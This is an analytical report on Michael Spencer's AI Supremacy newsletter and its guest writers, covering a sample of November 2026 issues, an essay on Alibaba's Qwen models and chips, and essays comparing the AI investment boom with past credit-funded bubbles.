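# Guest posts on AI risk, safety and policy in Michael Spencer's newsletter AI Supremacy

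## What is AI Supremacy, and who writes for it besides Michael Spencer?

AI Supremacy is a newsletter about artificial intelligence and the AI industry, published on Substack, a platform for free and paid newsletters on the web and by email. Michael Spencer edits the newsletter and writes for it, and he also runs guest posts, which are signed essays by outside writers. Readers interested in AI risk or policy need to distinguish Spencer's writing from his guests', because their views may differ from his and a single issue can contain both.

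Spencer is a commentator on technology news. Reletter, a directory of newsletters for advertisers, reproduces a profile that describes him as an "analyst, curator, researcher and emerging tech observer" who is "self-made, no PhD" and has strong opinions. Another Reletter page, *Michael Spencer*, describes him as an "amateur futurist" with 210,000 followers on LinkedIn.

### The newsletter

The directory Reletter dates the founding of AI Supremacy to five years before late November 2026, or about 2021, and counts 1,043 issues since then. It lists the newsletter as daily, but 1,043 issues in five years averages about four a week. Some issues are free and others are for paying subscribers only.

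The newsletter also sells advertising. An undated page for prospective sponsors, *Michael Kevin Spencer*, offers new startups a placement for $500. Spencer writes there that AI Supremacy took a year and a half to reach the top 35 paid newsletters in Substack's technology section. He says most of his readers are technology professionals who are active on LinkedIn, and he lists software engineers, managers and executives in technology, finance, sales and marketing. An apparently later version of the page, also titled *Michael Kevin Spencer*, describes AI Supremacy as the fastest growing of his several newsletters. Spencer wrote these claims to sell advertising, and they are probably some years old, but his description of the audience helps to explain why many of the guests write about software, investing or getting more out of AI tools.

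Spencer seems to have begun advertising guest work only after the newsletter's first years. An undated description on the *AI Supremacy* page of upcarta, a site that collects reading recommendations, lists op-eds, paper summaries and news of AI startups. The page's only recommendation dates from April 2023. The description on Reletter in November 2026 is nearly the same but adds "guest contributions". Spencer may well have published other people before he advertised it, so the change is weak evidence about when the practice began.

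### How an outside piece reaches the readers

Andi Roach, who writes a newsletter called The Complex Rebel, published an essay on the AI economy in AI Supremacy on 23 November 2026 and republished it in her own newsletter on 1 December. In a note above the republished version, *Meet Your Overlords* (Roach, 2026), she thanks Spencer for inviting her to contribute and for introducing her work to his readers. She also recommends that her own readers subscribe to AI Supremacy and includes a subscription link.

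Roach gained access to a newsletter audience that seems larger than her own, judging by likes. Her essay had 78 there after four days, against 18 on her own site. Spencer gained an essay of more than 5,000 words for an issue reserved for paying subscribers, and later a recommendation to Roach's readers. Roach kept the right to republish the essay, and her version has no paid label.

The two versions also have different subtitles. On Roach's site, the subtitle begins "Profit is real, demand is complicated". In AI Supremacy, those words came after a news flash about the falling share price of the chip maker Nvidia. Roach may have cut the news flash when she republished, but Spencer probably added it, since he did something similar with another guest four days earlier.

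That guest was Michael Fritzell, who writes Asian Century Stocks, a newsletter on overlooked Asian companies. He contributed a tutorial on a plugin that sets up Anthropic's AI model Claude for equity research (analysing companies' shares). It came out on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public. The headline is about the share offering, and only the subtitle mentions the tutorial. *ANT, the IPO of the Century* (Spencer and Fritzell, 2026) names both men in its byline, but they did not co-write it in the usual sense. Spencer wrote a long introduction to what he calls "today's guest post".

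Spencer's introduction to Fritzell's tutorial shows how he presents a guest. He begins with several paragraphs of opinion on Anthropic. He considers its models the best in the world but doubts its independence, because Google and Amazon own large stakes. He then polls readers on whether it makes sense to use AI for stocks and asks them to keep an open mind. The tutorial, he explains, is the third in a series on equity research, after a guide to investing with Claude and one on building a research analyst with a tool called Grok Bot, and more are coming. He then adds notes on Anthropic's other financial products before Fritzell's text begins.

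A series of this kind suggests that the editor plans subjects and finds writers to fit them. It also makes it harder to tell who wrote what. The issue includes Spencer's own remarks on AI safety, the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. He describes Anthropic as torn between its safety mission and its promotion of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, and refers to the company's "antics" over trust and safety. Someone who searched the newsletter for posts on safety and went by the byline could easily credit these remarks to Fritzell, whose subject was stock analysis.

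In the same introduction, Spencer says that he looks for guest posts among Substack's writers and that "my primary focus is helping my readers use Claude". He considers using the products part of keeping up with the technology. His stated purpose for guest posts is practical instruction and does not include debate about risk or policy. The statement dates from late 2026 and may not hold for earlier years, when Claude was a less obvious choice.

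Substack also lets a newsletter cross-post, which means sending another newsletter's post to its own subscribers and crediting the original author. We would learn less about Spencer as an editor from a cross-post than from either of the November pieces. A cross-post would show that he thought a finished article worth his readers' time, whereas Roach wrote at his invitation and Fritzell's tutorial was part of a series. When Roach republished her essay, it went in the other direction, from AI Supremacy to her own newsletter.

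### Five issues in November 2026

The five most recent issues on Reletter's page are a small sample of the newsletter's mix. Reletter lists their ages in days, so the dates below are calculated from the known date of the Anthropic issue.

| Date (2026) | Title | Subject | Access | Confirmed outside writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November | Grok Bot vs Dots | Comparison of two AI personal assistants | Free | None |
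| 19 November | ANT, the IPO of the Century | Anthropic's share offering; Claude for equity research | Paid | Michael Fritzell |
| 20 November | Anthropic's IPO in Pictures | Anthropic's share offering | Free | None |
| 23 November | Meet Your Overlords | The AI economy and its financial risks | Paid | Andi Roach |
| 25 November | Claude 2.0 | New features in the Claude app | Paid | None |

Two of the five issues carried an outside writer's work, and both were for paying subscribers. The number could be higher, because the directory doesn't give bylines for individual issues and Spencer uses guests for pieces like the guide to the Claude app. Two issues are mainly about AI products, two are mainly about Anthropic's share offering (one of these is also a tutorial), and Roach's is about the economy.

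None of these titles or subtitles mentions AI safety, alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) or existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). The word "risks" appears once, in Roach's subtitle, where it refers to finance. The sample covers eight days dominated by the largest share offering on record, so its proportions may not hold across a thousand other issues. Titles can also leave out relevant content. For example, the one on Anthropic's offering doesn't mention Spencer's comments on the company's safety mission.

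### The contributors

Reletter names twelve writers besides Spencer. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out Roach, whose essay appears among the latest issues on the same page. It gives no dates or post counts, so a person on it may have written once or many times. The descriptions are self-promotional, mostly in the first person, and read like the writers' own profiles.

Three of the twelve write about Chinese technology. CT Zhao used to work for Guancha, a nationalist news site, and for the Global Times, a tabloid under the Communist Party's main newspaper. Zhao now writes about technology from Hangzhou and says the opinions are personal. Han Chen, who works in Hangzhou and Beijing, covers AI, semiconductors and consumer electronics, and has contributed to the business magazine Caixin and the technology outlet PingWest. Dermot McGrath is an Irish investor who spent twelve years in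 China and co-founded a venture capital fund. He calls himself an optimist and looks for business opportunities in the technologies he covers, so he has a stake in their success that a reporter normally would not have.

The investment writers are Fritzell; Joachim Klement, an investment strategist in London; and Ayesha Tariq, a chartered financial analyst who writes on stocks and the wider economy. Weng Honn teaches stock investors to use AI, so he belongs partly with this group and partly with the writers on AI tools. Fritzell states in his profile that he writes without AI, but his contribution to AI Supremacy was a tutorial on using it.

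Four more contributors write newsletters that teach people to work with AI. Jeff Morhous, a staff software engineer, writes guides to coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Daria Cupareanu shows readers how to build systems that go beyond the chat window. Sid Saladi, who leads product development, reports on his weekly experiments to more than 11,000 readers. Gencay promises that building with AI will help people "earn more and live better". The twelfth contributor, Valentino Zocca, is listed without a description, with only the flags of Italy and the European Union beside his name.

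None of the eleven descriptions mentions AI safety, alignment or AI policy as the writer's field. Zhao, Chen and McGrath come closest to a specialism in public affairs, with their knowledge of China, but all three present themselves as writers on technology or business.

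## What have guest writers argued about AI safety, policy and geopolitics?

The guest essays that bear on policy are a long piece on the Chinese company Alibaba, published in November 2024, and two on the finances of the AI boom, by Howe Wang in January 2026 and Andi Roach in November 2026. None of the confirmed guest essays is about AI safety or regulation, but AI Supremacy has published more than a thousand issues, so other guest essays may well exist.

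Guest work is hard to trace partly because ElevenReader, an app that reads texts aloud, lists issues of AI Supremacy under Spencer's name even when someone else wrote them. Its entry for Wang's essay mentions Wang only in the description, and its entry for the Alibaba essay credits only Spencer. The app's page for Spencer's *Guest post guide for AI Supremacy* (2025) also lists "Agents are here, but a world with AGI is still hard to imagine", which either Spencer or a guest could have written. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

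### China, chips and open models

AI Supremacy published the essay on Alibaba, *Is Alibaba's Qwen the Open-Source AI Winner?*, on 13 November 2024 (Spencer, 2024). Its guest writer also wrote AI Proem, a newsletter that was then two or three months old and had about 100 subscribers. The writer republished the essay the following week as *Alibaba, the company behind Qwen* and thanked Spencer for his encouragement.

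Alibaba is best known for online shopping, but it also rents out computing power and develops Qwen, a family of large language models (systems that generate text, like those behind ChatGPT). The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. The writer argues that Chinese AI still did better than many expected. Alibaba became one of the most important companies in Chinese AI, perhaps the most important, because it works at every level of the industry, from chips to shopping apps.

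According to the essay, China built a separate AI industry partly to depend less on the West and partly because of the Great Firewall, the state's internet censorship system. The writer doesn't think this separation has stifled innovation, citing the number of Chinese companies competing with one another.

Alibaba turned to AI after a change of leadership. Its founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech in Shanghai that led to a series of government investigations, and the share price fell to $57 in October 2022. Daniel Zhang, then the chief executive, mostly prioritized online shopping. In late 2023 Eddie Wu replaced him and Joe Tsai returned as chairman, and they made AI and cloud computing central to the company's strategy.

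The main argument is that Alibaba can make money from a model it gives away by renting out the large amount of computing power needed to run it. Many Qwen models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained model and run it. Companies with fewer than 100 million monthly users pay nothing. Alibaba also runs ModelScope, a site that hosts other developers' open models, which need computing power too. Having start-ups as cloud customers gives Alibaba an early look at promising applications and, with their permission, data for improving Qwen.

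Alibaba has also invested in Qwen's competitors. In 2024 it put $1 billion into Moonshot AI and led funding rounds of $691 million for Baichuan and more than $600 million for MiniMax. These were three of the four start-ups then known as China's "AI tigers". Alibaba can therefore profit even if another Chinese company builds the better model.

The essay gives fairly good evidence that Qwen was popular. Developers had made more than 50,000 adapted versions of Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, compared with about 70,000 for Llama, from the American company Meta. The figures come from a Chinese article that Jeffrey Ding translated for his newsletter, ChinaAI. By that count Qwen was second, so the answer to the question in AI Supremacy's headline was "not yet".

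There is less evidence that Qwen was good. The writer quotes Leo Jiang, a former chief digital officer of the Chinese technology company Huawei, who considers Qwen the most competitive Chinese model. The writer treats this opinion as verification that Qwen is more accurate than most other Chinese models, but Jiang offers no test results. Much of the other evidence comes from Alibaba's executives and marketing.

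Spencer's introduction includes test results for a Qwen programming model that Alibaba had released two days before the essay appeared. The model scored 92.7 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but only 31.4 on LiveCodeBench, which uses newer and harder ones. Spencer writes that it rivals or surpasses OpenAI's GPT-4o, but he doesn't give GPT-4o's scores. He agreed with his guest on this subject, describing himself as already "bullish on Qwen".

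The section on chips matters most for American policy, and it is the weakest part of the essay. The writer's main example is the Zhenyue 510, a chip from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head that cuts delays in reading and writing data by 30%. This chip controls storage drives and doesn't do the calculations needed to train or run a language model, so it can't replace the American chips that the export restrictions cover. T-Head also works with RISC-V, an open standard for designing processors, which reduces its dependence on foreign designs, but Alibaba would still need a factory capable of making advanced chips. The writer claims only that this work is a step towards "potential greater independence".

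Qwen's success also doesn't show that the export restrictions failed. Alibaba might have built better models, or built them sooner, if it could have bought any chip it wanted. The essay doesn't compare Alibaba's actual progress with what it might have achieved without the restrictions. But its claim is only that Chinese AI exceeded expectations, which could be true even if the restrictions had an effect.

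A more serious objection is that anyone who downloads Qwen can run it on a competitor's cloud or their own machines, and then Alibaba earns nothing. The essay's partial answer is that 80% of China's technology companies and half of its large-model developers already use Alibaba Cloud. Many people in China who choose Qwen are therefore probably Alibaba's customers already. The company has no such advantage outside China.

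The essay also presents low prices as a strength, noting that the cost of using Qwen through Alibaba's own service had dropped by 97% in a year. A reader of the AI Proem version commented that cheap access of this kind doesn't last. In the reader's view, companies use it to attract developers and raise prices later. (The reader was also promoting an article on the subject.)

Since 2024 Alibaba has been less consistent about openness than the essay suggests. It has usually withheld the weights of its largest models, which it sells under the name Max. It did so with Qwen 3.7 Max in May 2026 but then released the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max, as the software developer Simon Willison reports on his blog. The newer model has 2.4 trillion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), more than 30 times as many as the largest model in the essay. Willison passes on another commentator's guess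 that Alibaba changed its mind because of a speech in which China's president, Xi Jinping, called for more open source. If the guess is right, the supply of open Chinese models depends on the government's wishes as well as on Alibaba's interest in selling cloud computing.

The investments in competitors look well chosen, at least technically. Willison compares the size of Qwen 3.8 Max with that of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from Moonshot.

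The writer discusses openness only as a benefit to developers and to Alibaba, and leaves out the risks. A company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, and people who download them can remove the safeguards.

AI Supremacy has probably run another guest essay on China, a version of one by Kyle Chan, an expert on Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Chan published "China's overlapping tech-industrial ecosystems" in his own newsletter, High Capacity. ElevenReader lists a piece under Spencer's name with a very similar title, "China's Technological Advantage -overlapping tech-industrial ecosystems", though Spencer could have written his own piece about the idea.

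Chan also discussed the idea with Hass in an interview on the Brookings website when he joined the institution. He argues that China's industries strengthen one another because they share suppliers and skills. Its makers of electric cars built on existing strengths in batteries, consumer electronics and ordinary cars. Its robotics companies can buy motors, sensors and gearboxes from a vast network of suppliers. A better battery or sensor also helps the makers of drones and robotaxis.

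If Chan is right, AI models are only one part of the competition between the two countries, and restricting a single input such as chips would leave many of China's advantages in place. But shared supply chains can also spread a shortage. Cars, drones and robots all need processors, so a country that can't get enough good ones may fall behind in several industries at once. The effect depends on which products need the most advanced chips rather than the older ones China makes itself.

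### Economic and financial risk

Howe Wang argues that credit funded three centuries of booms, and that their history shows how such booms break (Spencer and Wang, 2026). The essay appeared in AI Supremacy on 3 January 2026 as *How the AI 'bubble' compares to history*, though Wang's own title is "The Future on Margin (Part I)". It is unclear whether Wang wrote it for the newsletter or published it elsewhere first.

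Buying "on margin" means buying shares partly with borrowed money. If an investor puts in $100, borrows another $100 and buys $200 of shares, a 25% rise in the shares earns a profit of $50 (less interest), or half the original stake. A 25% fall loses half the stake, and a 50% fall loses all of it. Lenders usually demand more money or a sale well before then. When many investors have borrowed, these forced sales push prices down further and cause more forced sales. A boom funded by credit can therefore end more suddenly, and do more damage, than one in which people risk only their own savings.

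Companies that build things with borrowed money face a similar problem. In the early 1870s the American bank Jay Cooke & Company was paying for the construction of the Northern Pacific Railway and expected to recover the money by selling the railway's bonds. It couldn't sell enough of them and failed in September 1873, and the panic spread to other banks and railways.

Writing in Fortune (2026) five months after Wang's essay, the financial historian Liaquat Ahamed compared AI with the same railway boom. He writes that technology companies will spend between $800 billion and $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure over the next few years, or 2% to 3% of GDP. He considers this comparable to a few earlier investment booms, including the building of fibre-optic networks between 1995 and 2000. He thinks the AI boom is unusual in how few companies account for the spending, and names Amazon, Microsoft,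 Alphabet, Meta, Oracle, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The best argument against the comparison is that some of these companies are among the most profitable in history. The railways of the 1870s had to borrow before they had many passengers, whereas Microsoft and Alphabet could pay for their first AI data centres out of their profits. If a company invests its own profits badly, its shareholders lose money, but it doesn't leave lenders unpaid or cause banks to fail.

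That argument has weakened as spending has grown. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, reports that AI companies now need so much money that they are turning to outside sources and increasingly to debt. Some of the money comes from private credit, or loans from investment funds instead of banks. The BIS warns that this change raises questions about lending standards and financial stability. On this evidence, the AI boom is turning into a credit boom, although it did not begin as one.

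Another objection to any argument from past crashes is that people remember the booms that ended badly. Companies have also borrowed heavily to build things that paid for themselves, but few people call those bubbles, so a history of how booms break is likely to leave them out. To estimate the danger from AI debt, we would need to know how often large, debt-funded investment booms ended without a crisis.

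Asking only whether AI is a bubble may also be too narrow. When share prices are high, companies can raise money cheaply and build more, and what they build may earn the profits investors hoped for. High prices are then reasonable as long as investors keep believing in them. If investors lose confidence, the funding stops and the profits may never come. The boom can therefore be both justified and fragile, and heavy borrowing makes it more fragile because companies must repay their debts whatever investors believe.

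Concern about AI debt became more common during 2026. In *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Patterson and Mallaby cite a Bank of America survey in which almost 40% of fund managers thought that spending by the largest data-centre companies was the most likely cause of a panic in the debt market. They also discuss a complaint by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that bond sales by AI companies had caused a fall in the bond market. Large enough sales can raise borrowing costs for everyone else, including the government, even if the companies never default.

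At the end of July it was still unclear whether the investment in AI would pay off. In *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet*, Morgan Bazilian (2026) describes how AI financing spread from venture capital, in which investors buy stakes in young companies, to many kinds of assets. Bazilian, who directs the Payne Institute at the Colorado School of Mines, lists four tests of whether the spending was justified, all of which he considers unresolved: whether customers use the new capacity, whether it generates cash, whether investors can absorb the debt and whether the data centres get electricity.

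Roach returned to the subject in AI Supremacy in November 2026, warning in her subtitle, as Reletter gives it, that "the risks travel a lot further than you think". Growing AI debt is a good reason to take this warning seriously. Pension funds and insurers buy bonds and invest in private credit, so people who have never owned shares in AI companies could lose money if the borrowers can't repay.
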